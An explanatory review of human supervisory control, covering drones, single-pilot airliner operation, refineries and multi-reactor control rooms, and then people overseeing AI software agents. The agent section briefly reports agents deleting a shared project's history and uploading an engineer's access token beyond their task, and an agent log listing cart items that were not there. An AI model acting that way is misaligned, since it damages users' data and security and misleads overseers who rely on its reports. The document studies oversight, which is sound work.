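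Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated drones searching for targets. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) reports that management by consent clearly outperformed both management by exception and manual control. A later study by Ruff's group found no difference.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) reports the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) experiment that seems to contradict Ruff's first result. *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell) reports the same experiment with the same 12 people, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

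Each participant supervised four drones that had to destroy 19 targets in half an hour. Orders changed along the way, seven times in a quiet session and 13 times in a busy one. Three people used each version of the software:

| Version | What the computer did | Who armed and fired |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Showed the schedule as a table | The operator |
| Passive | Showed the schedule as a coloured timeline | The operator |
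| Active | Added warnings of busy periods and suggested changes to the schedule | The operator |
| Management by exception | Showed the timeline and gave up to 30 seconds' notice of each action | The computer, unless the operator stopped it |

Management by exception did best on several measures. Its drones spent the least time waiting for attention or doing something useless. In the busy session, its operators scored reliably higher than those with the active version (p = .032), but not reliably higher than those with the manual or passive versions.

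Worryingly, operators mistakenly destroyed eight targets that commanders had removed from the list, one in the quiet sessions and seven in the busy ones. The report's summary calls these friendly targets. In the busy sessions, people using management by exception and people using the manual version made more of these mistakes than the others. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that the management-by-exception group trusted the computer and did not check its strikes against the latest orders.

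That may be right, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between versions was far from statistically significant (p = .88). Three people used each version, and each person nominally had three chances to make the mistake in the busy session, so one careless person could have produced the pattern. People who fired every weapon themselves also made the same mistake, which complacency about automatic firing can't explain.

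The conflict with Ruff's first study is smaller than it looks. Mitchell and colleagues treat their active version, which did worst in the busy session, as the closest to management by consent. But the computer in that version only gave advice about the schedule and never asked for approval to fire. Its advice led operators to spend their time rearranging future deadlines while drones waited. Consent is level 5 on the scale of automation that the researchers used, and the experiment skipped that level. The experiment therefore compared a veto with a distracting planning aid, and it doesn't show whether a veto is better than approval.

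One comparison in the experiment comes close to measuring the burden of staying ready to intervene. The operators also had to answer questions by text message, and slow answers suggested they had little attention to spare. People with the veto had the same timeline as people with the passive version but did not have to arm or fire anything, so they should have answered faster. On average they answered more slowly, about as slowly as people with the manual version. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that they had to work harder to keep up with events in which they were not directly involved. Each group had only three people, so the result is weak evidence, but it is a reason to run a larger experiment.

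Operators with management by exception correctly cancelled an action 13 times, but they used the veto button for only five of these. The other eight times, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. They were apparently following the mission and changing it early. A count of button presses would have missed most of their interventions.

When operators had too much work, the best response was to neglect something on purpose. One operator in the busy session handled only two drones at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to look after all four, left one circling for almost five minutes, and missed six targets. Attending to only part of a system can therefore be sensible if the rest can safely wait, as a circling drone usually can for a while but an airliner losing height cannot.

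Experienced operators can handle far more aircraft when they only have to watch. Porat and colleagues found that one operator could supervise up to 15 drones but control only three. Supervising meant checking readings such as engine condition, while controlling meant running the mission and the drone's equipment. The gap reflects the extra work of controlling, so it doesn't show how much a power to intervene would burden an operator who rarely used it. The display also affected how quickly operators could check the drones. In the first of these studies, with five operators, checking one drone's health took five minutes with a paper list, but two minutes when the screen marked abnormal values and showed all the drones together.

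### One pilot awake

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly a large airliner alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. This would test in practice whether one person can both monitor and intervene, because the pilot who is awake has to watch the aircraft, handle any fault and decide whether to wake the other. European rules already allow one pilot to nap for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, but the proposed rest periods would last two hours or more.

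EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, commissioned research on the proposal and concluded in 2025 that nobody could yet show it to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The details are in Rutten, Zon and Roelen's *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (2025), where eMCOs are "extended minimum-crew operations" and SiPOs are "single-pilot operations".

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) reports the most relevant experiment, which put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator. The captain left the cockpit for a simulated rest, and the other pilot flew alone. In one scenario a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover and then had a heart attack. In the other, two hydraulic systems failed one after the other. The captain returned about two minutes after being called, but the procedure did not let the captain help until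 15 minutes after the call, to allow time to recover from sleep.

The pilots who flew alone rated how mentally demanding each period was, from 0 to 10. The table gives the median ratings:

| | While alone or with the captain still recovering | With the captain back on duty |
|---|---|---|
| Sick passenger | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Hydraulic failures | 7.9 | 6.8 |

Most pilots found the sick passenger manageable. The hydraulic failures were much harder, and two pilots gave them the maximum rating of 10, although two others gave 0. The ratings may understate the work of a pilot who is truly alone, because in six of the nine hydraulic runs the captain started helping before the rule allowed. Several pilots said a fixed waiting time was unrealistic in an emergency.

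Two mistakes show why a second pilot is useful. Seconds after the first hydraulic failure, one pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot and noticed only because this set off another warning. The pilot blamed the high workload. In the other scenario, a pilot turned towards Lisbon without noticing that strong winds had closed the airport, and the crew found the mistake when they reviewed the decision together.

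A second pilot is not a perfect safeguard, though. When the crews calculated how much runway they needed after the hydraulic failures, three of the nine left out the engines' reverse thrust, which was still working. That ruled out every nearby airport and added about an hour to the flight. Both pilots were present by then, and the researchers could not establish whether the omission was deliberate.

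Deciding when to wake the captain was itself a burden. With the sick passenger, four pilots called early and five waited until diverting was the only option. Those who called early tended to have less to do later. Pilots said they would be reluctant to wake a captain without a good reason, and one reported that weighing up the decision took "quite a lot of mental capacity". This is a rare first-hand description of the mental effort that a duty to intervene can demand before anyone acts on it. Clear rules seemed to remove much of the difficulty. Every pilot called the captain within a few minutes of the first hydraulic warning because the checklist required it.

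On quiet flights, the problem was instead boredom and fatigue. In a second simulator experiment, which EASA also published, five crews flew a long cruise with one pilot at the controls. The lone pilots found the workload comfortable but were bored throughout. Four of the five crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep, so being responsible for the whole aircraft evidently did not keep them alert.

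These experiments can't show how much worse one pilot is than two. The A350 study had no comparison crews who faced the same events with both pilots on duty from the start, and its captains had not really been asleep. Rutten and colleagues describe its results as only qualitative because so few pilots took part. The second experiment compared crews and found that they handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just returned early from a rest, but five crews are too few to rule out a real difference.

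EASA's conclusion also rests on more than the difficulty of combining monitoring with intervention. EASA lists five unsolved problems: detecting that a lone pilot has fallen ill, tiredness, grogginess after sleep, the loss of cross-checks, and visits to the toilet. Only the loss of cross-checks mainly concerns one person having to watch and act at once. The research found no technology or procedure that could replace cross-checks. Some of the other problems would remain even if monitoring and intervening did not interfere with each other.

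EASA now wants manufacturers to prove new cockpit systems, such as alertness monitors, on flights with two pilots before it considers removing one of the pilots. If observers recorded every mistake that the pilot monitoring caught or missed on those flights, they could also calculate the share caught, which accident reports don't provide.

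## What do process plants and control rooms show?

Control-room operators can lose track of the rest of a plant when one part of it needs attention. In one simulator study, crews of two running six nuclear reactors took minutes to notice a problem that crews of three saw within seconds. Plants reduce the danger by shutting down automatically and bringing in extra people during emergencies. But control-room operators, like pilots, nearly always have a duty to intervene, so plants provide little evidence about the downsides of that duty while everything is running normally.

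### Watching a plant and stepping in

In an oil refinery, computers adjust the valves and pumps while operators watch temperatures, pressures, flows and liquid levels on screens. *Multi-unit Operations in Non-nuclear Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and D'Agostino, 2012) describes a refinery with nine processes, each run by one operator from a console with about 250 controls and 2,000 indicators. Staff estimated that critical alarms, which call for immediate action, went off only about twice per shift across all nine processes.

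When something goes wrong, the equipment or the operator can shut the unit down, which engineers call a trip. The operator can also try to correct the problem while the unit keeps running.

| Response | Who or what decides | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic trip | Protection equipment, when a measurement passes a set limit | Check afterwards that the unit has shut down safely |
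| Manual trip | The operator | Judge in time that the unit is in danger |
| Manual correction | The operator | Work out what is wrong, change a valve, pump or target, and follow the effect |

Many plants change slowly, yet their operators can still face a sudden burst of work. Suppose 100 litres of liquid flow into a drum every minute, and a computer keeps the level steady by adjusting a valve on the outlet. Dirt gradually clogs the outlet pipe, so the computer opens the valve a little further each hour. The level stays steady, so an operator who watches only the level sees nothing wrong. After ten hours the valve is fully open. Once the pipe lets through only 80 litres a minute, the drum gains 20 litres a minute. If the drum has room for another 400 litres, the operator has 20 minutes before it overflows to deal with a fault that has been developing for more than ten hours. An overflow may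 upset the next unit in the chain and set off more alarms there.

### Taking over when the plant is abnormal

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described how automatic control can hide a failure until it is too late to correct it. She argued more broadly that automation requires people to take over when they are least prepared to do so.

People who control a process by hand constantly predict what it will do next and plan their actions. This gives them an up-to-date picture of the plant, which takes time to build. According to Bainbridge, manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who only supervises the automation has less reason to build that picture. If the automation then fails, she has to act quickly on very little information.

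An operator who takes over also has to act when the plant is behaving abnormally, so her usual responses may not work. If her manual skills are rusty, she may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. She then can't easily tell whether an odd reading comes from the original fault or from her own last action, and the further corrections she has to make add to her workload. Bainbridge concluded that a person taking over needs to be more skilled and less busy than average, but that automation tends to make operators less skilled and busier.

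Making operators record readings at regular intervals may not help, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Practice should help more, and Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, training them on a simulator. By this argument, a plant that hardly ever needs intervention may need to spend the most on training.

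A study of a simulated pasteurisation plant partly tests the argument in Bainbridge's paper, which reports no experiment of its own. *Operators' Monitoring Patterns and Fault Recovery in the Supervisory Control* reports that how people watched the plant in normal running was related to how well they limited the effects of faults. Those who coped well looked at the plant often and coordinated their control actions, while those who coped badly looked less often and concentrated on a few measurements.

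This supports Bainbridge's view that knowing the current state of a plant matters when something breaks. It also suggests that some supervisors of automated plants do have this knowledge. Everyone used the same automation and displays, yet they watched very differently. Being able to intervene was evidently not enough to make everyone watch well.

The study can't show that watching more of the plant caused the better recoveries, because more skilled or more motivated operators might have both watched more and recovered better. A stronger test would be to train a random half of the operators to check the whole plant regularly, then give all the operators the same faults.

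### One operator, several reactors

Small modular reactors, a new kind of nuclear plant, may make it much harder to watch everything during an intervention. Each reactor produces up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, and several companies plan to run a group of them from one control room. O'Hara and Higgins (2012), in *NRC Reviewer Aid for Evaluating the Human Factors Engineering Aspects*, describe US rules that required four licensed operators for one reactor and eight for a site with three. The rules did not cover larger sites. Flamand (2022), who supervises plant operations at the reactor company NuScale, reports in *Rethinking operations through digital control room design* that the company showed three operators could safely run its plant, which is designed for up to 12 reactors.

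O'Hara and Higgins warn that an operator dealing with one reactor may neglect the others or miss important changes in them. They base this partly on studies of people supervising several drones. Moray and Rotenberg found a similar problem in a simulated plant, where participants were slow to turn to a second fault. In a plant with one reactor, colleagues can take over an operator's other tasks while she deals with a problem, but this will be harder for colleagues who have several reactors of their own.

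The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a later version of this work in 2015, which lists questions for companies that want to build such plants. If a reactor trips or has another disturbance, does its operator need someone to take over some of her work? Will that person be on shift or on call? Will there be one for the whole site or one for each reactor? The NRC also wants clear criteria for when to call in extra people or transfer the affected reactor to another operator.

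Some events could leave nobody free to help. An earthquake or a loss of outside electricity can disturb every reactor at once. Trouble in one reactor can also spread to others that share its equipment, so an operator can't safely assume the rest will stay normal while she is busy.

Better displays might help, but it isn't obvious how to design them. One company's early plan needed eight screens for each reactor, or 32 for an operator with four. Operators can easily lose track of the reactors they aren't looking at when each has a separate display, but combining the displays makes it easier to mistake one reactor for another.

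### Who looks after the healthy units?

Other industries already run several units from one room. O'Hara and colleagues at Brookhaven National Laboratory studied this for the NRC by visiting the refinery and a remote intensive-care centre and reviewing research on drones.

At the refinery, extra staff help when a unit is in serious trouble, so the usual operator doesn't have to handle the disturbance alone while watching two other units. They also help with start-ups and shutdowns, which operators do by hand. Engineers check in advance whether each operator's workload is manageable, and can give part of a process to someone else if it isn't.

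In the intensive-care centre, one nurse watches about 30 patients in several hospitals, using cameras and vital signs. Colour codes show which patients are most seriously ill. When a nurse has to intervene with a critical patient, other nurses take over that nurse's less critical patients. Intervening mostly means calling hospital staff, who treat the patient, so the remote nurse's job is closer to reporting a fault than to taking the controls.

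According to Flamand, NuScale plans to keep one operator watching all the reactors. If one reactor needs attention, another operator takes control of it, and everyone can see from an icon on the displays who is responsible for it.

These plans differ in who has to learn about an unfamiliar unit. A nurse who keeps the critical patient already knows that patient, and her colleagues have to learn only about patients in less danger. At NuScale, the person watching never has to look away for long, but the operator who takes over the troubled reactor may know little about how the problem began. Bainbridge warned about this situation, although the operator who was watching can explain what has happened so far.

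A clear handover matters in either case. In drone studies, teams did better when each person had their own drones than when everyone shared them. One proposed explanation is that people sharing drones each assumed someone else was looking after a neglected one.

The Brookhaven review shows that these arrangements are practical, but it does not show how well they protect monitoring. It relied on staff interviews and one visit to each kind of facility, and it did not count the faults people missed before, during or after a handover.

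### Six reactors in a simulator

Researchers at the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, have studied people running several simulated reactors at once. In their first study, in 2019, two experienced former operators each ran three reactors alone. *Human Performance in Operation of Small Modular Reactors* (Blackett, Eitrheim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the participants had a higher workload when they worked on several reactors, but still completed their tasks. Neither confused one reactor with another, even when several had problems at the same time.

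The experiment was easier than a real emergency in two ways. Blackett (2023) explains in *Evaluation of a Basic Principles SMR Simulator for Experimental Human Performance Research* that participants had to walk to a separate workstation for each reactor, which made it hard to operate the wrong one. The simulator also couldn't present many alarms from several reactors at the same time.

*Staffing in Small Modular Reactors* (Arigi and Eitrheim, 2024) describes the next experiments, which used a better simulator and 20 licensed operators from the United States and Sweden. The operators worked in four crews of two and four crews of three, and each crew ran six reactors. The crews first watched the reactors run normally for about ten minutes, then faced increasingly difficult scenarios of 15 to 20 minutes, with planned work and faults on several reactors.

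In one scenario, a reactor's power rose abnormally. All four three-person crews noticed this on the large overview screen within seconds, but the two-person crews missed it for at least a few minutes. Three-person crews spent more time watching all six reactors, and some had one person do only that. Two-person crews usually took three reactors each and relied more on alarms.

If crew size made no difference and four of the eight crews noticed quickly, there would be only a one in 70 chance that those four were exactly the three-person crews. But Arigi and Eitrheim's crews also differed in training. The first two crews had only classroom training, while later crews practised on the simulator, and the two-person crews seem to have gone first. Training could therefore explain part of the difference.

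The crews also rated their workload from 1 to 10, and the ratings did not differ systematically between crews of two and crews of three. Arigi and Eitrheim suggest that small crews kept their workload manageable by monitoring less and checking each other's actions less often. Workload ratings alone would therefore not have revealed the most important difference between the crews, because a crew can monitor much less without feeling busier than usual.

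In some crews of three, the person dedicated to monitoring did it less well when asked to check colleagues' actions. The researchers directly observed people losing track of the plant while helping with an intervention, but did not measure how much those people missed.

Earlier Halden studies are less consistent about crew size. In one published in 2000, crews of two did better than crews of four in a simulated advanced plant but reported more workload. In another, from 2010, crews of three did their tasks better with one reactor process than with two, but had better situation awareness with two. They may have given up some of their other work to keep track of both processes.

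More recently, *A Computer-Based Procedure Tool for SMR Control Room Operations* (Rødsethol, McDonald and Eitrheim, 2025) describes licensed operators using digital procedures to manage six simulated reactors. The paper reports that the operators followed the procedures well, but that moving between reactors needed further study. The operators rated how easy the tool was to use, and a researcher observed them. Neither measure shows whether they missed faults on other reactors while following a procedure.

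### When thousands of alarms go off

Alarms are supposed to alert operators to problems they aren't watching for. But a serious disturbance may set off more alarms than operators can read, which engineers call an alarm flood.

A fire at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, killed two workers on 20 September 2022. The US Chemical Safety Board found that problems in several units had caused several vessels to overfill. Two employees then released liquid from one vessel onto the ground, where it formed a cloud of flammable vapour. According to *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire*, the control room had 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before the accident. The alarms contributed to delays and mistakes in handling the overflow.

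That is an average of more than five alarms a minute. Several operators shared them, but spending five seconds reading each alarm would have taken a combined total of more than five hours. The operators would have needed more time to decide which alarms mattered and respond to them. CSB's *Status Change Summary* reports that the refinery now investigates whenever a console has more than a set number of alarms in ten minutes.

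Operators faced a similar problem before the explosion and fires at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and the displays gave no useful overview of the process. *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a report by Britain's safety regulator, HSE, concludes that too many alarms made the operators' response less effective. People also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

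As on the space shuttle, operators in an alarm flood may miss a new fault among the alarms for faults they already know about. Like the aviation accidents, these two accidents can't show how often operators cope.

### What automatic protection leaves to people

A plant that shuts itself down doesn't need an operator who can react within seconds. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. Operators can shut down a plant by hand if it will stay safe for the several minutes they need to work out what is happening. If a failure becomes dangerous within seconds, the response has to be automatic. Bainbridge thought a plant without a reliable automatic response should not be built if the possible consequences were unacceptable. For failures that develop at speeds between these two, well-practised manual responses may give operators some extra time.

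NuScale's reactors have protection equipment that is separate from the ordinary control system. Flamand says this equipment needs no operator action to handle any accident in the plant's design basis, the set of accidents the plant must be able to withstand. If that is right, an operator who is busy with one reactor doesn't also have to act within seconds to protect another.

The operator can still correct small problems before they cause a trip, check that a shutdown has worked, and respond to accidents outside the design basis. Someone also has to notice if the protection equipment is faulty, which is particularly hard because it may sit unused for years. It is too early to say how many people this work requires. The Swedish nuclear regulator, SSM, points out in *A Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Taxonomy for Small Modular Reactors (SMR)* (2026) that no reliable operating experience supports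 the assumption that small reactors need fewer operators.

Where a plant relies on manual trips, operators may understandably hesitate, because a trip stops production and restarting can take a lot of work. Suppose a trip costs £1 million and the accident it would prevent costs £500 million. If the trip is safe and sure to work, an operator should trip the unit whenever the chance of an accident is above 0.2%. At a 1% chance, the expected loss from carrying on is £5 million, five times the cost of the trip.

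But if operators trip the unit every time the risk is 1%, about 99 of every 100 trips will turn out to be unnecessary. The operators and their managers will see the cost of every trip, but may never see the accident that the one necessary trip prevents. This could easily lead operators to wait for too high a risk before tripping the unit and to keep trying corrections instead. Each further correction also takes attention away from the rest of the plant. A manager who wants operators to trip early therefore has to accept many unnecessary trips without blaming the operators.

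## What happens when supervisors can pause software?

Pausing a software agent prevents its next action but doesn't undo the ones it has already taken. In recent studies, people who could interrupt an agent often weren't watching while it worked, and many later approved work that contained a mistake. As with other automation, no study seems to have compared them with people who could only watch, so it is unclear whether being able to pause an agent makes people monitor it better or worse.

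### What a pause stops

An AI agent works in a loop. A language model picks an action, such as running a command, editing a file or clicking a button. Other software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to pick the next action. A pause usually stops the loop before the next action starts. Whether it also halts the action in progress depends on the product.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to copy 10,000 customer records to a new database and email the 100 customers whose mailing addresses are missing. Partway through, she notices something odd and pauses the agent.

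| What the agent was doing | What the pause does | What she needs to find out before resuming |
|---|---|---|
| About to delete the old database | Prevents the deletion | Whether the new copy is complete |
| Copying records, with 6,000 done | Halts the copying, or lets the current command finish first | Which records are in both places, and whether starting again would create duplicates |
| Sending emails, with 40 sent | Prevents the other 60 | Who received one, and whether it was correct |
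| Waiting for a job it started on another computer | Often nothing, because the job runs separately | Whether the job is still running and what it will change |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's log of incidents with its own agents. One agent misread an instruction and deleted parts of a project's history from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. Pausing the agent just after the upload would have left the token on the cluster, and the engineer would still have had to cancel it.

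Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's Claude model to classify almost a million actions by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. A supervisor who pauses the software late can therefore usually repair the damage, provided she finds it.

To find the mistake, the supervisor has to compare what she asked for, what the agent planned and what it did. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) calls the differences between these the goal-plan-execution gap. For example, the agent's plan might correctly say "email customers with missing addresses", but the agent emails everyone whose address has no postcode. The supervisor could find this mistake by checking the sent messages, but not by rereading the plan.

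*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that overseers need an independent basis for judgement and a control that really stops the agent. An agent's own account of its work is not independent. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a participant who used an agent to order a pizza and side dishes. The participant believed the agent's log, which listed three items in the shopping cart when there were only two.

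Even a supervisor who understands the software's mistake may be unable to resume the task after a pause. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, two of whom found that correcting an agent partway through a task was unreliable. One said that the agent didn't get back on track, so the only solution was to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and newer agents may respond better to corrections.

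A supervisor can also forget that an agent is waiting, just as the warehouse operator might leave Robot 3 paused in an aisle. Microsoft's computer-use tool sometimes pauses when it needs information or confirmation from a person. If nobody responds before a time limit expires, the work stops, and someone may have to clean up a half-finished job.

### Approving each step or watching for trouble

People can supervise an agent by approving its actions in advance or by letting it work and interrupting when necessary. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) treats these as separate safeguards. It recommends that the agent ask for confirmation before an action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task, and that people be able to interrupt, pause or take over at other times. The two resemble the drone operators' management by consent and management by exception.

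As with the drones, the difference matters most when the supervisor looks away. If the programmer takes a five-minute phone call, an agent that needs no approval might finish copying the records, send all 100 emails and delete the old database. Approval requests also prompt her to look, and without them she has to notice for herself when to interrupt.

But people who are asked to approve many actions may stop reading the requests. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reports that users accept 93% of these requests and warns of "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention. It now also offers automatic classifiers that can handle many of the approvals.

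The 93% figure doesn't itself show that users are careless. Suppose that 70 of every 1,000 requests are for actions a user should refuse. A user who judges every request perfectly will refuse those 70 and accept 93%. Someone who refuses 70 at random without reading any will also accept 93%, but will stop only about five of the bad actions. To tell these users apart, researchers would need to know which requests were bad, and Anthropic's figure doesn't include that.

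Many users probably fall between these extremes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, how closely people checked an agent depended on the risk, the complexity of the task, their trust in the agent and the time they had. They tended to supervise it less as their confidence grew. That is sensible if the agent has performed well on similar tasks, but it also means that they will be checking least when a trusted agent makes an unusual mistake.

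An agent can also stop on its own to ask a question. On complex tasks, Claude Code does this more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that 35% of these stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval. These questions reduce the need to watch for problems the agent recognises, but they don't help when it is confidently wrong.

### What Anthropic's usage figures can show

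Anthropic also published the largest set of figures on how people supervise an agent in their own work. It measured how often Claude Code users turned off all approval requests and the share of turns they interrupted. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
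| Turns that the user interrupted | About 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic attributes the rise in interruptions to a change in how people supervise as they gain experience. New users approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company takes the rise as a sign of some active monitoring.

That explanation is plausible, and the figures count against the idea that experienced users simply stop monitoring. But every user could interrupt the software, so the figures can't show whether being able to interrupt improves or harms monitoring.

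The figures also leave out the mistakes that users missed, so the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns could reflect much better monitoring or much worse. Suppose new users should interrupt 10 turns in every 100 and interrupt five of those 10. Their hit rate is 50%. If experienced users also face 10 such turns and interrupt nine, their hit rate is 90%. But if they give the agent harder work and should interrupt 30 turns, interrupting nine gives them a hit rate of only 30%.

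Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks and that Claude Code's default settings steer new users towards approving each step. Another possible reason is that people still using it after 750 sessions differ from those who gave up after ten. They may be better programmers, or may have liked working this way from the start.

Many interruptions also had little to do with catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 of them by apparent cause. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users interrupted because they already had enough help (7%), wanted to do the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they wanted (5%).

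A fall in interventions can reflect better software rather than complacent supervisors. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 per session to 3.3. Over the same months, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, so they probably had less to correct.

Most turns are also too short to be good evidence about long periods of watching. Half last less than about 45 seconds, while the classic vigilance decrement appeared after half an hour. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. Longer turns give people more time to lose concentration or leave.

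A company could learn more by planting harmless mistakes in the work of users who had agreed to this, then counting how many they caught in time. To measure the effect of being able to interrupt the software, it would also need a comparison group that could only report mistakes.

### Four arrangements on the live web

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of supervising agents that use websites. The four differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely they involved the person. The 48 participants supervised agents on the live web, where an agent could take actions that were not in the user's interest.

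When people and agents worked from a plan, fewer problematic actions occurred. The plan had a smaller and less reliable benefit for how often people successfully intervened in the problematic actions that remained.

Designers should distinguish between these two results, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose 40 of every 100 tasks include a problematic action and people correct half of them, leaving 20 uncorrected. If planning reduces the 40 to 20 and people still correct half, 10 remain uncorrected. The number of harmful tasks has halved, although people are no better at noticing problems or intervening.

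The result on correction is also harder to interpret. People can correct only the problems that occur, so an arrangement that prevents more problems leaves fewer chances to measure how well people intervene. With 48 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, participants' comments suggest why more control might not have helped. Whether they intervened depended partly on recognising, while the agent was working, that a risky moment called for their judgement, and people have no reason to pause the agent when a click looks ordinary.

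### Do people watch while the agent works?

Most of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents live. Most never deliberately read the agent's reasoning as it worked, and those who looked at its log only glanced at it. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. They put more effort into setting limits and agreeing on a plan beforehand, and into reviewing the code afterwards.

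Their approach may be reasonable. They often gave the agent small tasks that it finished quickly, and a developer who reviews code before using it can catch mistakes without watching the agent make them. Watching live matters more when the agent does something that takes effect immediately outside the project, such as sending an email. We can't tell from 17 developers how common the habit is, especially since 12 of them worked for Microsoft, which also employed the researchers.

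Longer tasks make the choice harder. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who used agents daily. Ten said they often watched for errors or wrong assumptions, and one had stopped an agent that was looking in the wrong folder. But they mostly found the agent's log hard to follow, and watching felt like a waste of time. Eleven also switched to other work while they waited, and seven used their phones or social media.

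Pu and colleagues then built Sidecar, a chat that appears next to the agent's own chat. It answers questions about the work in progress and points out decisions the agent has made without instructions, but it can't change the agent's work. Sixteen people made short videos or simple web tools with an agent, once with Sidecar and once without, and the researchers recorded 119 waits.

| | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar |
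|---|---|---|
| Median wait | 76 seconds | 72 seconds |
| Share of waiting time on other browser tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Waits in which the person left the agent's tab | 26 of 56 | 7 of 63 |
| Median rating of mental demand, from 1 to 7 | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Six people said Sidecar helped them notice an unwanted decision while the agent was still working, but the study didn't measure whether they caught a larger share of mistakes. Participants also didn't always monitor the agent when its tab was open. One used a phone with the tab open, and many said they paid more attention to Sidecar than to the code in the main chat. Participants also rated the work as twice as mentally demanding, which could become a problem over a whole day.

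In these studies, the waits without Sidecar come closest to showing that staying ready to intervene burdens people. People who left to read email still had to remember that the agent might finish, get stuck or need an answer. Pu and colleagues call this "divided monitoring", and one participant described it as "your vigilance is everywhere". It burdened their email reading as well as their monitoring. But people would also have wanted to know when the agent had finished even if they couldn't interrupt it, and the study can't separate the effect of that curiosity from the effect of the duty to intervene.

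### Checking without finding the mistake

Reviewing work afterwards is a good substitute for watching only if people can recognise what is wrong. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 people who knew at least basic Python programming. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the built-in checks detected in two, and had a silent defect that they didn't detect in the other two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They could test the code, edit it or question the agent for as long as they liked.

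In one task, the agent had to calculate what a customer owed, and its code ignored refunds. A £50 charge followed by a £50 refund should leave a balance of zero, but the code would give £50. Neither running the task's example nor asking the agent to check its own work would necessarily reveal the error.

Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. Very few of the failures happened because participants did nothing, as the table shows.

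| How far participants got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the compulsory one | 65 |
| Checked a risk connected with the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed another two defects by less targeted means. In five tasks, they had the evidence in front of them and didn't see what it meant, like the pilots who looked directly at the wrong autopilot mode. A supervisor who feels sure that the work is right has no reason to pause or correct it, and participants were often confident when they were wrong. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks in which they left the defect unfixed.

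Programming skill seemed to help. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so Anthropic's experienced users may have become more used to interrupting without becoming better at recognising mistakes. But Dissanayake and colleagues studied only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and they tested them on finished code rather than live interruptions.

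A visible failure may make people more alert for a short while. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. If this effect is real, having to intervene improves monitoring until the agent's next success restores people's trust. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and across all the tasks, participants fixed about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a visible failure. A larger study is needed to test whether the alertness fades this way.

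Better displays don't necessarily solve the problem. In their final experiment, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues had 12 people judge whether an agent had answered questions correctly. The agent had already finished, and half its answers were wrong. One version of the display showed the agent's log and screenshots. The other also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each.

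| | Log and screenshots | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
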